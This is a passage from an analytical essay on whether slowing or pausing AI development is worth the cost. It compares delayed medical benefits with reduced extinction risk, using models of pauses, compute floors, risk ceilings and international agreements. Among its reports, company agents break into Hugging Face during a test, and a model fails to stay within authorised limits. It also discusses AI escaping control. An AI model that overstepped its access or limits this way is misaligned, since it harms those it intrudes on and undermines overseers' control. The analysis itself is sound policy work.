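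This is a good argument that a year would reduce the risk somewhat, but it does not show that the reduction would exceed 0.18 points, let alone 0.76. McAleese's guess of one point a year is above both thresholds, but a tenth of that would be below both. Researchers have much better evidence about how many people die each year than about how much safer a year of work makes AI, so the estimate of deaths can easily get too much attention because it is more precise.

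Grace also doubts that people must choose between slower AI and longer lives. She thinks existing techniques could already do a lot for medicine, and that developers might make more progress against ageing if they worked on medical systems instead of "agentic scheming gods". A reader of *The costs of caution* suggested slowing only large language models, since most medical AI looked quite different from them. Another reader replied that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would threaten civilisation.

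The distinction was easier to draw in 2023 than now. Amodei's virtual biologist is a general system applied to biology, and a rule that stopped developers from building it would also stop its medical research. A selective slowdown can preserve most of AI's benefits only if the useful systems are different from the dangerous ones.

### Rivals and races

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. He considers them plausible but gives no probabilities, so nobody can simply subtract them from the value of a pause. The most familiar is that AI development continues elsewhere, among less scrupulous developers or in less cooperative states.

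Grace replies that people too readily assume they are in an arms race. She illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10. If there is no catastrophe, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. The table shows the average result for the first player.

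| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player does not build | −10 | 0 |

The first player should build if the rival builds, since −6 is better than −10, and hold back if the rival holds back. With these payoffs, each player should always build if the risk of catastrophe is below 45%, do what the other does if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%.

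Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of research. If each player lost 100 instead of 10 in a catastrophe, mutual restraint would make sense at any risk above about 8%. But both players have to believe the risk is that high, since a government that put it at 2% would still race, and each has to be able to check that the other is holding back.

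Grace also describes a more detailed model in which unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. She finds that a developer's best choice is still to spend everything on safety, even though it is then certain to lose the race, because half the value of its safety work carries over to the rival, who wins with a safer system. She admits that the rival might not use the research.

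If foreign companies continued at full speed during a pause, their AI would still produce many of the cures on time. An analyst who objects that a pause would not slow rivals should therefore attribute less than a full year of deaths to the pause.

### Secrecy, enforcement and computing power

Governments might exempt national security from a pause, and Bostrom thinks this would push AI work from civilian companies into the armed forces. The shift could mean more destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater danger of coups and perhaps less competent safety work. The best reply, also from Bostrom, is that an international agreement covering all new frontier systems, with effective inspections, might prevent the shift. A pause by one leading company would also avoid it, but could last only until a competitor caught up, probably within months.

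Governments that use inspections to enforce a pause might build a powerful apparatus of control and become more totalitarian. Grace thinks people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a world government forcing everyone to keep a treaty they would rather break. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, and no inspectors are needed to prevent it. Many countries also avoid cloning humans, apparently without any detailed agreement. Similarly, most people would not want to build a kind of AI if they were convinced it would probably kill them.

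The comparison is more encouraging for AI that everyone thinks is deadly than for AI that might make its owner rich but has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Informal norms would probably fail to prevent the second kind. Some enforcement might still be tolerable, because inspectors could watch a few hundred large data centres rather than everyone's computer. This would stop working if dangerous systems could eventually run on ordinary hardware, a possibility Bostrom raises.

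A pause might also create a compute overhang, a buildup of computing power that allows faster progress once the pause ends. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, developers who had paused for three years could then train with eight times as much. Bostrom fears that the resulting leap would be riskier than steady progress and that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

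There are two good replies to the concern about an overhang. Companies order chips because they expect to use them, so a long pause would probably reduce the number they buy. Governments could also limit how quickly developers scaled up training runs afterwards. But new algorithms would be harder to control than chips, and Grace herself thinks the argument for keeping progress smooth could go either way. An overhang would also reduce the benefits lost to a pause, since rapid progress afterwards would make up for some of the delay.

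### Clumsy rules and pauses that never end

Bostrom worries that badly designed regulation would slow useful applications and create paperwork without reducing the real danger. Grace answers that regulators need no deep understanding of a technology to slow it down, just as breaking a car takes much less knowledge than making it run. This may be true, but it strengthens Bostrom's point about useful applications. Rules that slow everything related to AI would slow medical AI too, so a clumsy slowdown delays more useful applications than a precise one.

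A pause that comes too early could make people less willing to accept a later one. Warnings that nobody follows can have the same effect if no disaster happens. Druzin and colleagues note that the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause did not lead to one. Campaigners can reply that the letter made the danger better known, and Bostrom agrees that even failed campaigns might increase funding for safety research.

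For people now alive, the most harmful side effect of slowing AI development could be a temporary pause that becomes a permanent ban. Bostrom compares the politics of a pause to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. In his main case, superintelligence extends people's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, so a permanent ban would take away about 97% as much as extinction would. A one-year pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent would then do more expected harm through that chance than through all the deaths during the year. If superintelligence extended remaining life only to 60 years, a ban would take away a third as much as extinction.

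Grace finds the fear of an endless delay so strange that she suspects she has missed part of the reasoning. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise calls "now or never" a false choice. The history of technology gives some support to both sides. Grace lists many fields that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, some for decades. A law that expired on a fixed date unless renewed would reduce the danger of an endless delay, although legislators might keep renewing it.

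### What earlier slowdowns cost

One of Grace's examples shows that a slowdown can be easy to impose and very harmful. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Over 30 years that is 15 million deaths. But nobody knows how many of those people a vaccine would have saved. Companies had still not brought one to market almost two decades after the ban ended, so the ban may not have been the main obstacle.

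Economists have studied the American drug rules of 1962 more carefully. Congress passed them after the thalidomide disaster, and they required companies to prove to the regulator that a new drug was effective as well as safe. New drug approvals fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used the pattern before 1962 to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the rules. He then compared what patients lost by not having effective new drugs with what they saved by not buying useless ones, and checked the comparison against experts' ratings of the drugs. He found that the losses were far larger than the savings, and estimated that the rules' net effect was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug spending.

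His estimate depends on what would have happened without the law, which can't be observed. The easiest discoveries might have been running out anyway, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. In 1977, the political scientist David Seidman reviewed attempts to weigh up the rules and found that policymakers had received these analyses coldly. He thought part of the difficulty was that people disagree about the values involved.

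A result about useless drugs also doesn't carry over directly to AI, because a patient who buys a drug that does nothing has wasted some money and can try another. Peltzman shows that a safety rule can do great harm without anyone noticing, since the patients who would have benefited never learn what they missed, but he does not show that precautions against extinction do more harm than good.

Using newer evidence, Mulligan (2022) found that the faster approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. His earlier working paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that a proper accounting must include the unsafe substitutes people turn to when regulators hold back a product. Similarly, if careful companies delay an AI model, some customers could turn to a less careful company's model, and the delay would then reduce the danger by less than it seems.

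Estimates for nuclear power are much larger. In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, Peter Lang (2017) found that construction costs in seven countries fell quickly until about the late 1960s and then rose. He calculated that if the early trends had continued, nuclear power would now cost about a tenth as much as it does, and could have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent up to 9.5 million deaths, mostly from air pollution.

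The result is contested because it projects a short early trend over half a century. Eight doublings of total capacity would cut costs to 10% of their original level if each doubling reduced them by 25%, but only to 43% if each reduced them by 10%, and in that case far fewer countries would have given up coal. Some of the first American reactors also looked cheap because manufacturers sold them at a loss to win customers. Lang's work does not establish how much of the later rise in costs was due to safety rules, so the 9.5 million figure is better read as an estimate of the deaths an uninterrupted boom might have prevented than as the number caused by caution.

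### Programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 until late April over privacy concerns, providing a rare test involving AI itself. Within weeks, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers' output had fallen by about 50% in the first two working days of the block.

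That figure is much narrower than it appears, because it measures only the chance that a programmer released a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance was normally about 2.4% and fell by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and releases recovered after two days.

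The economists later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared how activity changed in Italy with how it changed in Austria, France and Spain between the four working days before the ban and the four after it. If activity in all four countries would have followed the same trend without the ban, the difference measures the ban's effect.

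Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on total output or quality. Italian users became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or other task) on a given day. But less experienced users, meaning those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became more productive. They were roughly 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that took a long time to find and fix, though they say ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

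The study is weak evidence of what people would lose if AI development slowed. Programmers could get around the ban with software that hid their location, and they could still use rival chatbots and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Four days is also too short to show what people would lose in a year. Above all, the ban took away one early chatbot for a few weeks, while under a slowdown people would keep the tools they have but wait longer for better ones. AI systems now write a large share of the code at some companies, so the same ban would probably be much more disruptive today.

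### The pauses of 2026

Companies have since begun to slow parts of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

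The Associated Press reported a further pause at OpenAI in September. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These accounts give dates but don't measure what anyone lost. If a two-week pause had delayed every benefit of AI everywhere by two weeks, it would have led to at most 2.4 million deaths, a loss that a 0.03 percentage point cut in extinction risk would have offset. The actual loss must have been far smaller, because competitors kept working and customers kept the models they already had. Both companies also released new models in September. A better estimate would start from what the shelved model could do that the available ones could not, and few people outside OpenAI know that.

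Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is more ambitious and seeks an extra year or two. It proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Few people expect more from AI than Amodei does, so by his own forecasts a delay would mean a great many more deaths. Without any of the reductions in the table, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk is 10%, that is about 15% of it. With all the reductions, removing less than 4% of the risk would be enough.

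Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Such delays avoid most of the side effects on Bostrom's list, since they need no inspectors or treaties and end when the company has fixed the problem. But a company that delays bears the full cost in lost sales, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people, so companies left to themselves will probably delay too little.

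President Trump opposed any slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and CBS News quoted him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On the reduced figures above, he would be right to oppose a two-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by less than about 0.36 percentage points, or if a more reckless developer used the time to take the lead.

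## Comparing ways of slowing by their cost and the risk they remove

During a year's delay, developers can stop training new models and use all their computers to serve customers, switch the computers to safety research, or keep training more slowly. Any of these might delay a cancer drug by a year, but they would not make AI equally safe, and some could make it more dangerous.

### Risk from waiting and risk from advancing

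The distinction between state risks and step risks, which McAleese took from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, also applies within AI development. A powerful system that is already running poses a state risk, which grows with time because the system has some chance of escaping control each month. Training a stronger system adds a step risk, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Developers who work more slowly take the same steps but spend more months running a dangerous system at each level of capability.

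In this invented example, developers need ten advances to get through a dangerous period, and each advance and each month adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. At one advance a month, the total hazard is 0.20, which gives an 18% risk of catastrophe. At half that speed, the advances still add 0.10 but the 20 months add 0.20, so the total rises to 0.30 and the risk to 26%. The slower pace makes people safer only if the extra ten months of safety work cut that total by more than a third.

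Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. They point out that stopping progress is risky if a dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, already exists, whereas economists who study growth and existential risk often assume that stopping is perfectly safe. If progress stopped for good, the yearly hazard would never fall, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

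In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the total state risk by multiplying the hazard at each level of technology by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens that time, so it lowers the total as long as technology eventually becomes safe enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting survival. If technology never becomes that safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people have more to lose and less need for extra consumption, so a sensible government would spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest existential risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

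Step risk, which the paper calls transition risk, can change this. If an advance is equally dangerous at any speed, hurrying brings the danger forward without adding to it. But running several risky experiments at once may be worse than running them one after another. Suppose that doubling the pace in the invented example quadrupled the monthly step hazard. Going either twice as fast or half as fast would then raise the cumulative hazard from 0.20 to 0.25. According to a passage from the newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), step risk can limit the safest speed, but that speed stays above zero while any state risk remains.

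This is a good answer to the view that stopping is automatically safe, but it gives much less support to speeding up AI. In their 2024 working paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration of all technologies together, so that vaccines speed up as much as dangerous viruses, and they assume that governments regulate well. In the slides, they show that if safety policy improves with time rather than with technology, faster progress can turn an avoidable catastrophe into a certain one. Treaties and safety research probably do need time, at least in part. And a government that stopped AI development before dangerous systems existed would have little state risk from AI to escape by speeding up.

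### Six ways to slow a company down

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a leading AI company in the period when most of the danger might arise. It starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed the company uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to make its models more capable and 5% for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. The monthly hazard is

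(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each additional 0.69 of S halves the danger from every later system.

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI. It judges that the risk would fall to about 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. If the leading developers stopped, a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up, so Gan lets each stage of progress arrive at most 12 months late.

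The model also needs a figure for how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan treats the system of assessors and caps as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research must be for that pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Each month of research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. This "fitted productivity" is the AI Futures Project's guess in another form, not a measurement.

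*How to Pace the US Frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists four options: a temporary pause with all computing power serving customers, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a lag on the models used for AI research, and a ceiling on each company's monthly risk. Gan adds a pause in which the freed computers do safety research, and a "safety floor", which takes computing power only from customers. He adjusts each option to delay progress by up to 12 months, except the safety floor, which causes no delay. The table shows the risk that remains under each option, compared with 75% at full speed.

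| Rule | What the company does | Risk at the fitted productivity | Risk if safety research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserves most computing power for customers and safety | 16% | 60% |
| Pause with safety research | Moves computers from capability to safety research for a year | 20% | 54% |
| Safety floor | Moves computers from customers to safety research | 46% | 68% |
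| Pause for customers | Gives customers all the computers for a year | 63% | 69% |
| Risk ceiling | Slows down when the monthly risk reaches a cap | 65% | over 99% |
| Research lag | Uses only older models to do AI research | 68% | 87% |

Five of these rules cause the same maximum delay, but at the fitted productivity the risk they remove ranges from 7 to 59 percentage points. Whether a slowdown is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on things other than how long it lasts.

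The risk ceiling does surprisingly badly because it slows the company late, when its systems are most dangerous. At full speed, three-quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months. A ceiling limits how fast risk builds up, but a company can stay near the limit for a long time. Gan's ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% together, would permit a total risk of 77% over the 30 months that the deadline allows.

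This ranking depends on how safety research works. If its productivity also rises with the amount of computing power available, the ceiling leaves a risk of only about 1%, less than any other rule, because the late months are then the best time to learn. In all ten versions of the model that Gan tries, compute floors reduce the risk by at least 15 points and the pause with safety research reduces it by at least 21, while the ceiling increases it in several. A government that doesn't know which version is right has a good reason to prefer rules that put resources into safety research early.

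### Slowing down without learning anything

If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors raise the risk from 75% to about 80%, and the research lag raises it to about 92%. The risk rises because, as in the invented example, the company takes the same steps but spends more time with dangerous systems.

A pause works differently because the extra months all come at one level of capability. The company's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard during the wait and removes 0.20 later, so the risk falls from 75% to 70% even though nobody learns anything about safety. The two effects cancel for a pause that begins in month 12.8. After that, the paused system is so dangerous that waiting adds more risk than it removes, and a pause starting in month 15 raises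 the risk by about 8 percentage points.

The benefit comes from a compute overhang, which people usually cite as an objection to pausing. This result depends on Gan's assumption that a faster advance is no more dangerous. If catching up rapidly makes each advance riskier, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, even an early pause could increase the risk.

When safety research does work, pausing remains worthwhile for longer. To isolate the effect of learning, Gan also considers a company that resumes at its old pace. One more month of waiting then changes the cumulative hazard in two ways:

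hazard removed = rate of learning × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start, the net benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The first system is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so a month of learning is very valuable. The net benefit shrinks as the systems become more dangerous and less of the danger remains to be prevented. At the usual level of safety research, it turns negative at month 15.9.

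Bostrom expects safety work to go faster once researchers have the real system to study, which would favour a later pause. Gan tests a case where safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge no longer applies to the final systems. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause that begins immediately. A government unsure when to pause therefore loses little in this case by starting too early.

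### Learning first and catching up later

Gan mainly asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times his ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even if the company used all its computers for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, because 20 times as much computing power makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. The work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, the work would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

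The policy he proposes begins with the company doing only safety research for a year. By the end of that year its computing power has quadrupled, so the research that once needed half of its computers now needs an eighth. The company can then repeat the full-speed path exactly a year late and use the other seven-eighths for safety.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted value. At that minimum, an 8% risk remains and customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. If the government can be confident of the full fitted productivity, it is enough for the company to learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its computing power while it catches up. This version also leaves a risk of about 8%, but customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value. Better evidence about safety research would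 therefore greatly reduce customers' losses, even before the research itself improved.

The 13% figure makes the policy look gentler than it is, because customers would get nothing for 30 months. The percentage is low because computing power grows so fast that, at full speed, customers would receive almost 14 times as much value in five years as in the first two. Losing 13% of the five-year total therefore means losing about 1.8 times what they would have received in the first two years. If the dangerous period lasted 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the loss would rise to 43%.

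Gan also assumes that the company's computing power keeps doubling while it has no customers. The policy depends on having far more chips later, which a real company would struggle to buy without customer revenue. Public funding might solve this, but Gan's figures do not include that expense. The cheaper version has the same problem for 7.5 months, which investors might tolerate.

### From lost services to lost lives

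Gan measures what customers lose, but not how many cures are delayed. His formula values computing power the same whether people use it to write advertisements or to look for a cancer drug. He does not convert the lost services into lives or weigh them against the risk.

The earlier upper limit of 62 million deaths a year allows a rough comparison. If AI could have prevented every death during the 30 months without services, the policy would result in 155 million more deaths. A 1.9 percentage point cut in extinction risk would save as many lives in expectation. If losing control of AI means that everyone dies, Gan's policy cuts extinction risk by about 35 times as much.

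The 75% starting risk is far higher than most estimates, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. In his model, a lower starting risk scales down the hazard at every stage. If full speed carried a 5% risk, the same policy would leave about 0.3%, a cut of 4.7 points, which still exceeds 1.9. The conclusion depends much more on how productive safety research is. If 30 months without services removed only a tenth of a 5% risk, the policy could cause more deaths than it prevented, at least if we count only people now alive.

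A government could avoid much of this loss by letting hospitals and medical researchers keep their AI services. It could also choose the safety floor, which does not delay new capabilities. In Gan's scenario, the floor would reduce customers' share of computing power from 45% to 25%, which by his formula lowers the monthly value of their services by about a quarter. The risk would still be 46%, so the floor looks more attractive as a first measure than as a complete policy.

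Governments can also slow the use of AI rather than its development. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for adopting a new technology gradually while society is still learning about its harms. Gradual adoption gives people time to notice problems that appear in ordinary use, such as fraud, before they spread. It offers much less protection against a system that escapes from the laboratory during testing.

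### When a rival keeps going

Gan's first paper represents the foreign rival only as a 12-month deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind the leader and at first gets 81% of its progress by copying it. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

The results depend heavily on what happens when one country finishes. The first column gives the risks if this ends the danger from both countries, for example because the winner's AI can defend against the other's. The second gives the risks if each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes.

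| Policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Each country must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader alone adopts a risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Under the first assumption, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The difference is small because Gan assumes that the follower's systems carry no risk until they reach the level where the leader stopped. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, since a leader who pauses alone for more than 12 months loses the lead. The risk ceiling is worse than racing because the leader slows down near the end, so the follower catches up when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

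An agreement becomes harder to keep as computing power grows. A country that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 after two. Inspectors would have less time to discover the secret development, so inspections would have to become more intensive and expensive. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9 they cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of inspection delays that point to month 31.8, while doubling it means the countries never agree. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can check it, the agreement can last until month 25.5.

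These dates are illustrative, because Gan had no evidence for the values he gives to survival and strategic control. When he replaces the example's risks with those from his own simulations, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so the threat of a response would not deter it. Inspections just strong enough to make cheating unprofitable on average would still fail to catch it in time in 68% of cases.

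Rivals with similar computing power have even less time. A follower with as much as the leader could erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at Gan's main inspection cost. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, far beyond any of these dates, so it would need much cheaper inspections or limits on new chips. If neither country could add computing power, the time needed to catch up would stop shrinking, but the leader would also lose the growth that lets it learn first and catch up later with little loss.

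## Checking whether a published analysis counts both sides

Gan at least calculates what customers lose when a company slows down. Many influential documents about AI give no such figure, so readers have to work out for themselves whether including one would change the conclusion. Six questions help:

1. What would happen if the decision went the other way?
2. Do the benefits come from the risky step itself, or would people have them anyway?
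3. Are the benefits and harms in comparable units, such as lives or years of life?
4. Whose gains and losses count, and are they the same people on both sides?
5. How much do people lose by waiting?
6. Does the writer treat uncertainty about benefits in the same way as uncertainty about harms?

An analysis can do badly on some of these checks and still be useful. Jones measures extinction risk and longer lives in the same units, but his second model leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom calculates how long to wait, but counts only people now alive. Unequal treatment of uncertainty is harder to spot. For example, a writer may dismiss a cure for ageing as speculation but accept an equally speculative account of how AI would escape control, or the reverse.

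### A report on risks and a book that wants a ban

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how to make it safer. They wrote it with more than 100 experts, after governments at the Bletchley Park AI summit asked for a series of such reports.

The blog barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces a passage in which the writers explain that they focus on risks, although AI also brings significant benefits in healthcare, science and education. They add that misuse and malfunctions could make people trust AI less and adopt it more slowly. This is close to Russell's argument that people need safety to get the benefits.

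The report's limited scope is defensible because, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes, it makes no specific policy recommendations. A pharmacist can write a guide to a drug's side effects without deciding who should take it. But a minister who read only this report would be badly prepared to decide on a slowdown. In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm. They don't mention there that acting early could also delay an effective treatment.

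Yudkowsky and Soares can't use the same defence for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. But they seem to favour building it eventually. They predict extinction from superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, and they deny that humanity must choose between now and never. They are therefore proposing a long delay, which raises the question of what people would lose by waiting.

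If they are right about the risk, the answer hardly matters. Suppose the risk is 95% and superintelligence would prevent every death if it went well. A 30-year ban would then lead to an expected 93 million deaths (5% of 62 million a year for 30 years). The ban would save as many lives if it lowered the risk by only about 1.1 percentage points.

If the risk is 10%, the same ban would lead to about 1.7 billion expected deaths. To offset those deaths, it would have to lower the risk by about 20 percentage points, which is twice the total risk. Only someone who also counted future generations, or who expected much smaller benefits from AI, could then support the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares can safely leave out the benefits for readers who share their near-certainty of disaster, but other readers need an estimate of them.

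### Safety limits set in advance

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised stronger requirements for meeting that standard. OpenAI (May 2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

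According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as a relevant risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. None of these criteria concerns how useful the capability is. OpenAI says that it wants to "unlock the benefits" of AI, but that statement of purpose doesn't explain how much risk a given benefit would justify, and the word "sufficiently" leaves that judgement to the company.

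Leaving benefits out of day-to-day safety decisions can still be reasonable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold requires more safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe the harm may be. They argue that whoever sets a risk threshold should always consider benefits, even if the people who later apply it do not.

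Speed limits work similarly. A council considers drivers' time when it sets the limit, but a driver can't exceed it just because a journey is important. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing its test results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

A reader can run the earlier break-even calculation in reverse to see what a risk limit implies about the benefits. By expected value, a limit of 1% makes sense if successful AI would improve the future by about 1%. Someone who expects large benefits but still wants the 0.001% limit that Hendrycks and colleagues propose must have a reason other than expected value.

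Koessler and colleagues would have companies use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, rather than follow them mechanically, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too risky if the capability has substantial benefits. This flexibility is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it lets companies reopen the question that the limit was supposed to settle. This is partly why it matters who sets the limits, and Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to do it.

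### How nuclear and drug regulators count benefits

British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the expense would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement, but they don't have to prove each year that the electricity is worth the risk.

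The benefits matter earlier, when regulators choose the limits. Koessler and colleagues report that American regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. This baseline was realistic because people would still have used electricity if nobody had built reactors. But few regulators seem to have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries.

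Copying risk limits from other industries would work badly for AI. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators are also much stricter about larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit, for example, falls with the square of the number killed, from one in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths to one in a billion for 1,000 deaths.

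If the Dutch rule covered 8 billion deaths, it would allow a yearly probability of only about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. Ord's estimate of natural extinction risk is equivalent to one in a million a year, so natural risk alone would exceed this limit, even without AI. The rule is meant for accidents at power stations, and applying it to human extinction doesn't make sense.

Shipping regulators estimated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that this method could miss many of AI's benefits, because revenue may not reflect fundamental scientific advances.

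Drug regulators weigh benefits against harms for each drug. In 2005 the makers of natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales after a few patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The American regulator allowed sales to resume in 2006 with strict monitoring. About one in 1,000 treated patients had developed the infection, a risk no regulator would accept from a headache pill, but the drug reduced relapses by about two-thirds.

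This approach suits medicines because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit and can refuse the drug. People who live near a reactor can't refuse its risk in the same way, so they need a fixed limit more. AI resembles the reactor in this respect. But electricity is worth about the same whichever reactor produces it, while one AI model might improve advertisements and another might help cure cancer. A single limit for all models could therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

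When drug regulators approve a drug, they compare its benefits with its side effects but still leave out what patients lost during the years of trials and review. Peltzman tried to measure that kind of loss for the 1962 American drug rules.

### A plan that promotes AI

Safety researchers may also leave out benefits because markets already pursue them. Customers pay for useful AI, so companies have a strong reason to find uses for it, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. This is a good reason for a research group to specialise in risk. It doesn't excuse leaving the benefits out of a proposal for a ban, because companies can't sell what the law forbids them to build. It also doesn't excuse people who promote AI and leave out catastrophic risk, because markets handle that risk much less well.

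*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens with a statement in which President Trump looks forward to scientific breakthroughs and new industries, and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance in technology. The White House (2025) listed over 90 federal actions when it announced the plan, and promised "a new golden age of human flourishing".

The plan does address some serious dangers. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomes its section on testing the most powerful systems for new national security risks, including cyberattacks. *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, also lists measures on biosecurity and on interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. These measures could reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

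But the White House plan mentions these dangers without weighing them against the benefits. If you removed every sentence about the dangers, the main advice, to win the race, would stay the same. The plan gives no probability of catastrophe and no estimate of how much a race would raise it.

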